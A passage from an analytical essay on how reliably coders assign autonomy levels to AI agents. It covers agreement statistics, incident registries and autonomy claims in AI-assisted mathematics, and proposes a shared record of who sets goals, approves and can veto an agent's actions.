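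The more serious errors are likely to come from carrying a label from one field to another. A hospital that buys software that is "autonomous" in the billing sense may only be getting a program that reads photographs. A lender whose staff click "approve" on every loan might say its system has a human in the loop and assume that Article 22 does not apply. After SCHUFA, its lawyers would need to find out how the staff use the score.

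## How often readers agree on an agent's autonomy level

Two people can use the same scale, read about the same agent and still give it different levels. If this happens often, a level is a poor basis for a certificate, a product comparison or a court's decision about who pays for damage. Several researchers have measured how often readers disagree, though mostly on small samples.

### Measuring agreement

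Researchers call the people who assign labels coders, and the written rules they follow a codebook. The simplest way to compare two coders is percent agreement, the share of items they labeled the same way. This can be high even if the coders are guessing. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, an online lesson in research methods, gives the example of a collection in which 90% of the items are irrelevant. Two coders who each picked 90% of the items at random to label irrelevant, and labeled the rest relevant, would still agree on about 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

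A measure called kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read descriptions of 20 agents and label each one "asks first" or "acts alone". Kappa, a measure of their agreement, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

| | Second coder: asks first | Second coder: acts alone | Total |
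|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: asks first | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| First coder: acts alone | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Both coders chose "asks first" for 11 of the 20 agents and neither chose it for 5, so they agreed on 16 agents, or 80%. The first coder chose "asks first" for 70% of the agents and the second for 60%, so chance alone would produce 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

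For the same rate of agreement, kappa is lower when one label dominates. If one coder had chosen "asks first" for 18 of the agents and the other for 16, and they had still agreed on 16 agents, chance agreement would be 74% and kappa only 0.23. A low kappa can mean that the coders often disagreed or that nearly all the items were alike.

By convention, a kappa below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is close to perfect. Coders have to record their labels before they discuss them, because discussion can lead them to agree even if the codebook is unclear.

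Studies with three or more coders use measures related to kappa, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. For ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. With the usual quadratic weights on a five-level scale, a one-level disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-level one.

### The two bookings on each scale

In booking A, the travel agent program bought a $240 flight at 2 a.m., within the woman's $300 limit, and then told her. In booking B, it proposed a $420 flight and she approved it with a tap. The table gives the best-fitting level for each booking and the main point a careful coder could dispute. The table includes Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale, which Cihon and colleagues summarise. At level 2 of that scale a person approves the action, and at level 4 the AI acts and then informs the person.

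| Scale | A | B | What coders could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1978) | 7 | 5 | A is 10 if the main point is that the agent decided the job needed doing |
| Simmler and Frischknecht | 4 | 2 | Very little |
| Endsley and Kaber | 10 | 7 | B is 9 if showing her only one flight counts as selecting it |
| Endsley and Kiris | 5 | 3 | A is 4 if she can still cancel |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 4 | A is 5 if the coder rates that purchase alone |
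| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 | 3 | Whether spending $240 is a critical decision |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 3 | A has no clear level if the ticket is non-refundable |
| TGP, applied by analogy | A3 | A2 | Very little |
| Safin and Balta: autonomy | 5 | 4 | A is 4 if the $300 limit counts as a checkpoint |
| Safin and Balta: reach | 5 | 5 | Both are 4 if the tickets are refundable |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Semi-autonomous or fully autonomous | Approval-gated copilot | Which of two rules applies to A |

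Coders would probably agree about B more often than about A, because the woman's tap is easy to see and most of these scales have a level for approval.

Three of the disputes about A would be settled if the example specified whether the ticket was refundable. *You Shall Not Pass!*, the survey of developers that adapted Endsley and Kiris's scale, counts the power to override an action afterwards as a veto, so a refundable ticket would put A at level 4 and a non-refundable one at level 5. Whether the ticket was refundable also affects A's level on Zhao and colleagues' scale, which requires reversible actions, and on Safin and Balta's scale of reach.

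Other disputes arise because coders rate different things. Feng and colleagues' scale is for rating the ongoing arrangement between user and agent, but a coder who looks only at what the agent did at 2 a.m. will see no user involvement.

The registry's rule for delegated tasks conflicts with its rule for programs that run continuously. The curators would have to decide which rule takes priority, because no facts about the booking would settle the conflict.

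Even if coders agreed on every fact and rule, they would place the bookings at the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale but two levels apart on Sheridan and Verplank's.

### Coding from thin evidence

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that do scientific research, mostly in computing. One person read the papers in full and rated the autonomy of 24 working systems. At level 1, the AI can search and write code, but a person directs it. At level 2, it completes one stage of the research alone, and at level 3, it links several stages. At level 4, its results determine what it does next. Level 5, open-ended research, is only an aspiration.

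A second coder then rated ten of the systems, chosen at random, without seeing the first coder's labels. The two coders agreed on the autonomy level for only 50% of these systems. Agreement was 90% on which materials the developers had released, 60% on how they checked that a result was new, and 60% on whether they disclosed how they had selected the result.

Ten systems are too few to measure agreement precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76% for five matches out of ten, and from about 60% to 98% for nine out of ten. The gap between 90% and 50% could be luck, since a gap at least that large would turn up more than one time in ten if the two labels were equally easy to match.

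The second coder also worked only from abstracts, which might call a system "autonomous" without mentioning that a person approved each experiment. Missing information probably explains some of the disagreement, but it doesn't easily explain why the coders agreed most about released code, which Ding and colleagues say abstracts rarely mention.

The levels themselves leave room for disagreement. Ding and colleagues base them on five questions:

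- Who chooses the problem or the next action?
- Who judges whether a result is new and valid?
- Does the system run experiments without approval at each step?
- Does it revise its hypotheses in response to results?
- How much do its developers disclose?

A system can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. CAMEO, a 2020 materials research system, is at level 4 because each physical measurement determines the next experiment. But the survey also lists people as involved at every step, so a coder who cared most about approval could defend a lower level. The question about disclosure is even harder to justify as part of an autonomy level, because keeping the records secret doesn't make a company's agent less autonomous.

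Ding and colleagues treat their levels as coarse labels and rely more on what developers released. They also mark any level that is based only on the developers' claims.

### Coding from complete evidence

Coders still disagree when they have much more information. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers use source code to score ten applications on five attributes, each with three possible grades. The researchers' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64.

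| Attribute | Kappa | Why raters found it hard |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents interact | 0.67 | |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | Approvals can cover very different kinds of action |
| Environment | 0.60 | A restricted agent may still reach other systems through their interfaces |
| Observability | 0.47 | Logs may help developers but not users |
| Actions | 0.30 | Developers can add their own tools or other frameworks |

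The low figure for actions makes agreement look harder than it was. In the final scores, eight of the ten applications had the top grade for actions and none had the bottom one, so chance agreement was high. If the raters used each grade about as often as it appears in the final scores, they agreed on actions about 78% of the time and on human involvement about 84% of the time, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.30 and 0.65.

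Human involvement is hard to score when one application contains several agents with different settings for it, as AutoGen, the toolkit behind these applications, allows. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one agent that involves a person and others that don't. Under their written rule, a mixed arrangement gets the middle grade, but in the final scores GraphRAG has the lowest autonomy grade and Dream Team the highest. The person may be the main source of input in one and only a fallback in the other, but the rule doesn't include that distinction.

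The raters in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) had even fuller evidence: screen recordings, every prompt, and transcripts of the participants thinking aloud. Twenty professionals spent 30 minutes using the same coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Two of the researchers then rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept, on a five-level scale from an agent that handles the task alone to one that needs continuous human involvement.

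The coders' ratings matched exactly in 10 of the 20 sessions and were one level apart in the other 10. The weighted kappa was 0.65, which Ma and colleagues call substantial. A difference of one level can still matter a good deal, since it could change whether a participant counted as "hands-on" or "hands-off", two groups that Ma and colleagues later divided at the boundary between neighbouring levels. They resolved every disagreement by discussion before dividing the participants.

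A likely reason for these disagreements is that people changed how they worked during the session, so the coders had to summarise half an hour of varied behaviour as one number. Missing information can't be the main reason, because the coders could replay everything that happened.

The researchers agreed much more often about specific behaviour in the same sessions. They labelled how each person planned, carried out and reviewed the work, and what the session mainly achieved. The planning labels, for example, separated people who pasted in the whole brief from those who explored the data and broke the problem into parts. The researchers agreed on 91% of 80 labelling decisions, with a kappa of 0.84, and on all 20 decisions about reviewing. These labels had an advantage, though, because the researchers created them from the sessions themselves, while the five-level scale came from earlier work.

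Participants' own ratings were even less reliable. The 12 people with less data-science expertise rated themselves, on average, about one level more involved than the researchers did. Seven overstated their involvement and none understated it. One designer said the human usually leads, but sent the agent only two prompts, the first of which contained the entire brief. The participants were rating their normal work, which may explain part of the gap. Still, surveys of how closely users supervise their agents could easily overstate the supervision.

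### What better rules can do

Choudhuri and colleagues had the highest agreement when rating how much autonomy software developers said they would accept. Their coders asked a fixed series of yes-or-no questions and stopped at the first yes. The first question was whether the developer refused all AI help, followed by whether the AI could only make suggestions, whether a person had to approve its actions, and whether a person could veto them. About 8% of answers fell between two levels and got an in-between label.

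The order of the questions settles some awkward cases. One developer would be "happy for AI to take over code review" but wanted a mandatory human review afterwards. The first half of that answer suggests full automation, but the answer goes to level 3 because the question about approval comes earlier in the series.

Three language models from different companies applied these rules to 1,535 responses, and the majority decided each label. Two researchers then independently coded the answers of 67 of the 448 developers. The weighted kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, 0.95 between the first researcher and the models' majority label, and 0.92 between the second researcher and that label. Krippendorff's alpha across both researchers and the majority label was 0.93.

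The task behind these impressive figures was easier than rating an agent. The coders interpreted short statements about what people wanted, and didn't have to work out what a system had done. Choudhuri and colleagues also finalised their lists of telltale phrases after looking at the full set of answers, so the rules suited the material. However, one of the two coders had no part in developing the rules, which makes it less likely that they agreed only because they shared unwritten assumptions.

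*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of AI incidents, gives a better idea of how much difference rules can make, because it measured agreement before and after improving them. Two language models from rival companies coded reports of AI harm, including what, if anything, had stopped the system. On that question, kappa was 0.23 in the first trial. Perez then wrote rules for the cases where the models disagreed and tried again. Kappa rose to 0.56 and then to 0.77, the last time on incidents that had not been used to write the rules.

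That improvement did not fully carry over to the main study of 1,400 incidents, where the coders agreed on this question 80% of the time but kappa was only 0.46. Most incidents involved no stop, which raised chance agreement to about 63%. The main study may also have contained kinds of cases that the trials missed.

Perez also labelled each system as non-agentic, assistive or agentic. This label was among the least reliable, and he settled the contested cases himself. Using these labels, he found that something stopped the system in 18% of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23% with assistive ones and 32% with agentic ones, but he reports this finding with caution.

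Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Perez reviewed 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, picking harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding of five. Two models trained on similar text, or two people with the same training, may misread a report in the same way.

### Catalogues that don't measure agreement

Several widely used sources of autonomy labels have no figure for how often readers agree on the labels. For the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, one curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked them all. *The Agent Incident Registry* rightly reports no agreement statistic, because the second person could see the existing labels.

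The curators mark 113 records, or 23%, as debatable. The doubt is about who acted, for example whether the agent caused the harm or a person did by relying on its output. It isn't directly about the autonomy level, but it affects which records count as cases where an agent acted. They label 380 records that way, and 124 of those (33%) involved real harm to somebody. Without the debatable records, the share is nearly the same, at 100 of 315 (32%).

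The developers also calculated the lowest and highest possible shares. The share is 27% if every debatable record with harm is counted as someone else's act and every debatable record without harm as the agent's. The opposite assignment gives 42%. Neither extreme is likely, so the true figure is probably well inside that range. But a difference of a few percentage points between the registry and another catalogue is too small to mean much.

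The registry's autonomy labels have had no similar test, although harm rates differ widely between them. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those labelled "assistant", 8% of those labelled "approval-gated copilot", 24% of those labelled semi-autonomous and 54% of those labelled fully autonomous.

A few borderline labels could noticeably change the gap in harm between the "fully autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" groups. The "fully autonomous" group has 59 records, 32 of them with harm. If another curator moved ten of those 32 to "semi-autonomous", the share of records with harm would be 45% in the "fully autonomous" group and 28% in the "semi-autonomous" group, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17.

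The pattern also results partly from how incidents reach the registry. Most records about less autonomous systems come from researchers who found a weakness before anyone was hurt, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems come from real attacks or failures. When the developers adjusted for this across the whole registry, the four shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

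Staufer and colleagues divided the work on their index of 30 agents by topic. Seven of them each handled certain kinds of information for all the agents, so one person's understanding of the scale probably shaped every autonomy level. That makes the levels more consistent with one another, but if that person misread the scale, the same error could affect all 30 agents.

Another annotator checked each of the 1,350 entries, and 37 (about 3%) had discrepancies. This is reassuring about the index as a whole but gives little information about the autonomy levels, because the entries also include simple facts such as prices and release dates, and checking someone's answer is easier than rating an agent afresh. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

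The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that Perez also used, has an optional coding scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the registry's developers, the scheme includes a judgement about autonomy. Because the scheme is optional, a count of incidents by CSET's autonomy label may leave out many reports.

### "Without human intervention" in mathematics

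Mathematicians give credit for ideas, so it matters to them who did what. Papers on AI in mathematics often call a result "autonomous", though people usually had some part in it.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, produced a paper on a topic in arithmetic geometry "without human intervention". *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also credits Aletheia with the entire research process, but adds that a research team gave it the problem. The two accounts are compatible if "intervention" means help after the work has begun.

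Aletheia also worked through 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It narrowed down the possible solutions, and human experts then checked which were correct and new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* both count four problems it solved autonomously. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five "seemingly novel autonomous solutions" in the same study, plus eight cases in which the agent found an already published answer.

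One of these problems, number 1051, counts as autonomous if the label describes the central result and AI-assisted if it describes the whole paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that translates proofs into a form a computer can check, reports that Aletheia solved the main case autonomously. The published paper extends that solution, and *From Solvers to Research* attributes most of the additional material to people and AI working together.

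In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of another Erdős problem, number 728, by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that some people briefly believed a later version of the proof relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant that it wasn't autonomous. They were mistaken, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the proof was autonomous.

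The implied rule seems to be that a person may choose the problem, run the system and announce the result, but may not contribute a mathematical idea. Mathematicians credit one another in a similar way. A student gets credit for her proof even if her supervisor suggested the problem and a referee checked the proof.

Formal scales for AI research use stricter standards. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, from 0 to 4, based on who controls the work, who carries it out and who has the authority to accept the result. At level 2, AI does substantial parts of the research but people verify it. The Erdős solutions from the 700-problem study would fit level 2, since human experts decided which ones counted. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, requires less autonomy at its highest level, where a person still brings the idea, outlines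 a plan and verifies the results.

Computer-checked proofs reduce the need for human verification, but they don't show how autonomous the work was. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the software checks a proof against the formal statement it was given. It doesn't check whether that statement captures what Erdős meant or whether the result is new. It also can't detect whether a person suggested the key step.

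### Separating the causes

The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, has been rated on at least three autonomy scales. Feng and colleagues use it as an example of their top level, 5, where the user only observes. Ding and colleagues put it at level 4 on a 0–5 scale, because its results feed into its next steps. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at level 2 on a 0–4 scale, because people still decide whether to accept its findings.

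These ratings would differ even if everyone agreed on what the system does, because one scale describes the user's role during the work, another describes how the system uses its results, and the third takes into account who judges those results. More careful coding would make each rating more reliable, but the ratings would still differ.

An agreement study in which all the coders use one scale can't detect this kind of difference. It tests whether coders apply a rule in the same way, which they can do even if the rule doesn't capture autonomy. For example, coders would agree perfectly if a codebook gave level 5 to every product with "auto" in its name.

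The studies are more helpful about the other causes, though none isolates all three. Ma and colleagues' coders had complete records and still disagreed, so missing information can't be the only cause of disagreement. Perez's trials are the best evidence that vague rules matter, because agreement rose as he clarified them, but those rules covered how systems stopped, not autonomy.

It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from rating the wrong unit, such as a whole session instead of one decision within it. Ma and colleagues got better agreement when they coded each phase separately, but the labels for the phases were also more concrete than the five levels. Either change could explain the improvement. A fair test would apply the same five levels to each phase.

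The disagreement in Ding and colleagues' survey is the hardest to interpret, because the second coder worked from abstracts rather than full papers and also had to combine the answers to five questions into one level. They have left a second reading of the full papers for future work. If agreement on autonomy stayed near 50% in a larger sample of full papers, the use of abstracts could no longer explain the disagreement.

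## What a shared definition would need

The three ratings of The AI Scientist come from scales that measure different things, but all the raters could have worked from the same facts, such as who picked the topic, what the system did between experiments and who judged the paper. A shared definition of autonomy could therefore be a shared record of such facts, from which users of each scale work out the system's level. The failures of existing scales suggest five requirements for this record.

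### One type of action at a time

The record should describe a type of action in a stated configuration rather than a whole product. Claude Code's range of 1 to 4 on the user-role scale is of little use to a buyer, because it covers planning, editing and running commands under several approval settings. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for security teams, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one mistake could permanently delete a legitimate message. A single level for the whole job would have to cover both actions.

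Coders also need to know how finely to divide the actions. A workable test is to split a type of action whenever its two parts would get different entries in the record. The travel agent program's purchases up to $300 and over $300 are separate types, because the woman has to approve only the larger ones. Coders don't need to split them further by airline.

The recorded configuration should include the agent's model, tools, settings and limits, as well as the date and the agent's operating conditions. Shajari describes a trading agent that can lose the authority to trade alone because the market has changed, even if the agent hasn't. Anyone relying on an undated record would miss that loss of authority.

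### Separate entries for separate questions

The record needs six entries: goal, trigger, choice of step, approval, veto and fallback. Existing labels have gone wrong by merging them.

The goal and the trigger can come from different parties, as when the woman set a goal in March and her agent noticed a cancellation in June. The trigger also has to be separate from the approval. Copilot got the lowest autonomy label for the EchoLeak attack because the user had started the interaction, although nobody had approved the leak. The choice of step needs its own entry because a person can approve a step after the agent has already narrowed the options to one.

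Approval and veto differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The veto entry should also give the time allowed, since having half a second to object is very different from having half a day. Raters most often lack the information to fill in the fallback entry. Fallback separates level 3 from level 4 for cars, but Cihon and colleagues had to leave it out when they scored agents from source code.

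### The basis for each entry

Coders should mark each entry as observed behaviour, a design setting or a maker's claim. Otherwise, a level based on what Replit's agent did in one incident looks the same as a level based on the most autonomy a customer could give it. Ding and colleagues used this kind of mark for Claw AI Lab, a research system. Its developers claimed that its results feed back into its next step, but the material they released did not show how.

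Coders also need a "not disclosed" option that is separate from "none". Without it, they have to guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the findings. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop HubSpot's Breeze agents, so the right entry for an off-switch is "not disclosed" until somebody tests whether one exists.

### Written rules for borderline cases

The incident registry's curators had one rule for delegated tasks and another for programs that run continuously, and the 2 a.m. booking fell under both. A codebook should settle such conflicts in advance, with an example for each. Four rules would cover much of the trouble so far:

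- If an agent goes ahead because nobody answered, as AutoGen can, the approval entry is "none" and the veto entry gives the time allowed.
- If the user has let a classifier decide, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the approval entry is "standing permission, applied by software".
- If an outside event sets the agent going, the trigger entry names the event and whoever treated it as a reason to act.
- If a person can undo an action but can't stop it beforehand, the veto entry is "none".

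The last rule differs from *You Shall Not Pass!*, the survey of developers, which counted a later override as a veto. Either choice would work if everyone made the same one, but separating vetoes from later overrides seems safer because some actions can't be undone.

Some cases will stay unclear whatever the rules. When an answer in that survey fell between two levels, the researchers counted it at the lower level in their summary of the results. In their main statistical model, they kept the uncertainty by treating the answer as somewhere between the two.

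### A level that anyone can recompute

Anyone who wants a single level should compute it from the record by a published rule. Other people could then spot any grades that depart from the rule, as two of Cihon and colleagues' did. A rule for the older vocabulary of loops can be very short:

1. If a person must approve this particular action before it takes effect, the person is in the loop.
2. Otherwise, if a person gets notice of the action and enough time to stop it, the person is on the loop.
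3. Otherwise, the person is out of the loop.

"Enough time" needs a number, which would differ between a missile-defence gun and a contract. If the veto entry is "not disclosed", the result should be "on or out of the loop" rather than a guess at one of them.

A published rule can't remove the need for judgement. Suppose an owner raises an agent's spending limit but starts requiring approval for each purchase. Shajari calls this kind of change a "lateral reconfiguration", because it narrows the agent's authority in one respect and broadens it in another. Anyone who writes a rule that ranks the new arrangement as less autonomous has judged that approvals matter more than limits. Publishing the rule at least lets other people see and dispute that judgement.

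### The record for two bookings

Here is the record for the types of action behind bookings A and B.

| Entry | A: replacement flights up to $300 | B: replacement flights over $300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The woman, by standing instruction | The woman, by standing instruction | Setting |
| Trigger | A cancellation that the agent noticed | A problem that the agent noticed | Observed |
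| Choice of step | The agent | The agent, which offered one flight | Observed |
| Approval | Standing permission | Per-action approval | Setting for A, observed for B |
| Veto | None | Not needed, as nothing happens without approval | Observed |
| Fallback | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The important differences are in approval and veto. Both purchases went smoothly, so nobody has established what the agent's fallback is if it pays and no ticket arrives.

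The next table gives the levels that follow from these entries, and whatever else each scale's users would have to find out.

| Scale | A | B | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, on or out of the loop | Out | In | Nothing |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Nothing |
| Sheridan and Verplank (1978) | 7 or higher | 5 | Whether the agent reports its actions |
| Endsley and Kiris, as adapted in *You Shall Not Pass!* | 4 or 5 | 3 | Whether she can undo the purchase |
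| Safin and Balta: reach | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | Whether she can undo the purchase |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 or no level | 3 | Whether she can undo the purchase or switch the agent off |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Semi-autonomous or fully autonomous | Approval-gated copilot | A rule for standing permissions |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Probably 4 | Probably 4 | Records of the agent's other actions, and the user's controls |
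| Kugele and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | How often she gives input over time |
| METR's time horizon | Unknown | Unknown | Tests of ability |

A seventh entry, for whether anyone can undo the action, is probably worth adding because it would settle two of these rows and help with a third. An eighth, for whether the agent reports what it has done, would settle Sheridan and Verplank's row. No entry about who did what could produce a time horizon, which measures ability. Ability has to be measured separately, and a shared definition of autonomy would do better to leave it out.

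### Proposals that meet part of the list

Zeltser's matrix is the closest in form. It has one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, even if a person still approves every action. Within the row, a security leader sets the autonomy of each kind of action on five levels, which Zeltser adapted from the driving levels. They run from a person doing all the work to an AI that acts alone and faces an audit afterwards. The other columns are:

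- the person who answers for the AI's actions
- the gate, where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action
- the harm that remains possible, and the safeguard that limits it
- the events that reopen the decision, and the date when the row expires

The expiry date is a good idea that most autonomy scales lack. If the woman's permission had run out after three months, she would have had to decide whether $300 was still the right limit.

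The gate column is less suitable for a shared record because it combines approval, veto and reversal. The matrix also has no column for what triggers an action. Its rows are policy, so they describe what a leader has allowed rather than what the agent did. Zeltser wants teams to enforce each row through their tools' permission settings, or by manual checks where the tools fall short, but an outside coder would still need the logs to find out whether that worked. Many organisations have no policy to start from. In a 2026 survey by the security training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, 39% said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

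The reporting checklist by Ding and colleagues is stronger on evidence. It lists eight disclosures for papers about AI research agents. For each one, it gives the failure the disclosure guards against and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. One item deals directly with autonomy. Authors should list every point at which a person entered the process, to guard against hidden human labour. At least one such point was disclosed for 21 of the 24 systems in the survey, though other points may have gone undisclosed.

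The checklist also sets a strict standard for traces, the records of what a system did during a run. A trace should include the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, and a screenshot or selected transcript is not enough. A coder would need roughly this much to mark an entry as "observed". Only nine of the 24 systems had released traces or even the random seeds for repeating a run, so for most of them a coder would have to rely on settings and claims. The checklist does not distinguish approvals from vetoes, or standing permission from approval of one action.

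Better evidence about approvals may come from online shopping. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that purchases by agents need cryptographic proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes sign-in standards. Such proof would let an airline or a court check the approval entry without trusting the agent's maker, but it would not show how carefully the person had considered the approval.

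### Standards in progress

Standards bodies are working on many of the parts a shared definition would need. The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had dozens of projects under way in mid-2026. Guidance on human oversight and a standard for AI system logs were close to final. The committee was at an early stage of work on human-machine teaming, the data to include in incident reports, and a second amendment to its AI terminology. None of the project titles mentions autonomy levels for agents.

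Several of these projects could still supply entries for the record. Logs would provide observed behaviour, and a standard incident report could include the six entries. ISO says a draft framework for describing AI methods and capabilities is meant to give everyone involved a common understanding of a system. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* extends an earlier specification on controllability. The AI Standards Hub, which catalogues such documents, describes an approach in which designers identify the exact points where control can pass between the system and a person or another outside agent. A designer who did this would have most of the information needed for the fallback entry.

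The European committee that writes standards to support the AI Act has drafted a standard on human oversight, which DIN, the German standards body, published in August 2026 for comment until October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into reviewing afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state, which supports defining veto, reversal and fallback separately. Its headings also include the time available to react and cases where nobody could intervene in real time, but no autonomy levels.

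The engineering association IEEE is closer to writing a scale. In May 2026 it approved a project for a *Standard for Classification and Maturity Assessment of Industrial Intelligent Agents*, which will classify factory agents by their role, the systems they connect to and their responsibilities, and will also include maturity levels. Classifying agents by role and setting fits the requirement to rate actions in a configuration, but a maturity level could easily combine what an agent can do with what the factory should let it do. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a project from 2024, avoids this by covering only capability. For a planned standard on benchmarking agents, IEEE prefers objective yes-or-no measures wherever possible, which would also suit questions like whether an agent waits for approval.

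In the United States, NIST has concentrated on security and on making agents work together. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. That work matters for the approval entry, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell whose permission the agent had.

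### Objections

Different purposes may need different definitions, even with a shared record. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones. That breadth is useful for determining which systems a law covers, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose between two products. The record therefore lets each group write its own rule for computing a level.

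But coders can also disagree about which action they are recording. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency and the court disagreed about whether the credit score was a decision. Coders who disagreed about that would fill in records for two different actions. The records would show their disagreement, but only a legal rule could settle it. A court would also want to know how heavily the bank relied on the score, which none of the six entries covers.

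Simple levels are also useful to the public, because most people will never read a table of six entries. MIT AgeLab had good reason to propose just "driving" and "riding" for cars. A label that a maker computes from a record can be just as short, and it doesn't have to be a number. A user would learn more from "Asks before spending more than $300" than from "level 4". The maker could publish a line like this for the few actions that worry people most, such as paying, deleting and sending messages, and keep the full record available for anyone who wants to check it.

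A harder objection to answer is that makers may design their agents to get a particular label. A company could turn "no veto" into "veto" by adding a ten-second countdown that hardly anyone sees, or claim per-action approval while showing so many requests that users stop reading them. A minimum time for a veto would help with the countdown. Measuring how users respond, such as the share of planted dangerous commands they refuse, would help with the requests. The European draft has a section on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. A determined company could still find weaknesses in any published rule. But designing for the label is welcome if it leads a company to add a spending limit that the agent can't ignore.

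Detailed records also take effort. An agent with ten types of action and three modes would need 10 × 3 × 6 = 180 entries. If the coders follow Zeltser and cover only actions whose mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, an agent with three such types and two modes needs 36. Staufer and colleagues collected 1,350 entries for 30 agents, or 45 for each, so this amount of work is feasible for a research team, but it may be too much for a small company with a dozen agents.

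Keeping the records current could take more work than writing them. Shajari's method would reduce this work by having software track what each piece of evidence depends on and recheck only what a change could affect. If the woman changed her payment card, for example, nobody would need to reconsider who set the goal. A new model would require rechecking more of the record, particularly if the agent itself judges when to ask for approval.

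### How to test the proposal

No one has shown that coders would agree more often with this record than with an ordinary scale. The second reading of full papers that Ding and colleagues plan would not compare two methods. A better test would have three groups of coders rate the same systems:

- One group gives each product a level on an existing five-level scale.
- Another uses the same scale, but for one type of action in a stated configuration.
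- The last group fills in the record for that action, and a published rule converts it to a level on the same scale.

Comparing the groups that use the scale directly would show how much narrowing the unit being rated helps. Comparing the two groups that rate a single action would show whether separate entries add anything. Endsley and Kiris's scale would be a sensible one to use, because the developer survey has already turned it into a fixed series of questions. The record would need the extra entry on undoing an action.

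Each group should have at least three coders, so that one unusual reader can't decide the result. Every coder should get the full papers, documentation, code and any logs, and should record their answers before discussing them. The groups also need equal training and the same number of worked examples, or the record might do better only because its users had more practice. The people who write the rules should not use any of the test systems to develop them.

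The sample has to be much larger than ten systems. Suppose two coders using the scale agree on 50% of systems, and the record would raise agreement to 70%. A study that rates every system both ways needs about 95 systems for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the record would raise agreement only to 60%, the study needs about 390. It would need fewer if the same systems were hard to rate by both methods.

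Finding 95 systems with enough public evidence would be difficult. Ding and colleagues' survey includes 20 that have released code, and Staufer and colleagues' index has 30 agents, many of them closed products. Researchers could rate several actions from each system, but ratings from the same system would tend to be similar, so 95 actions from 30 systems would provide less information than 95 separate systems. The sample should also include plenty of agents at each level, since coders can easily agree if nearly every agent belongs at the same level.

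Coders can agree on a wrong rating, so the researchers should run some of the systems, leave a request for approval unanswered and see whether the agent goes ahead. They should also time the coders. If the record took four times as long and raised agreement only from 70% to 75%, most buyers and regulators would be better off with an existing scale and a clear statement of which action it describes.
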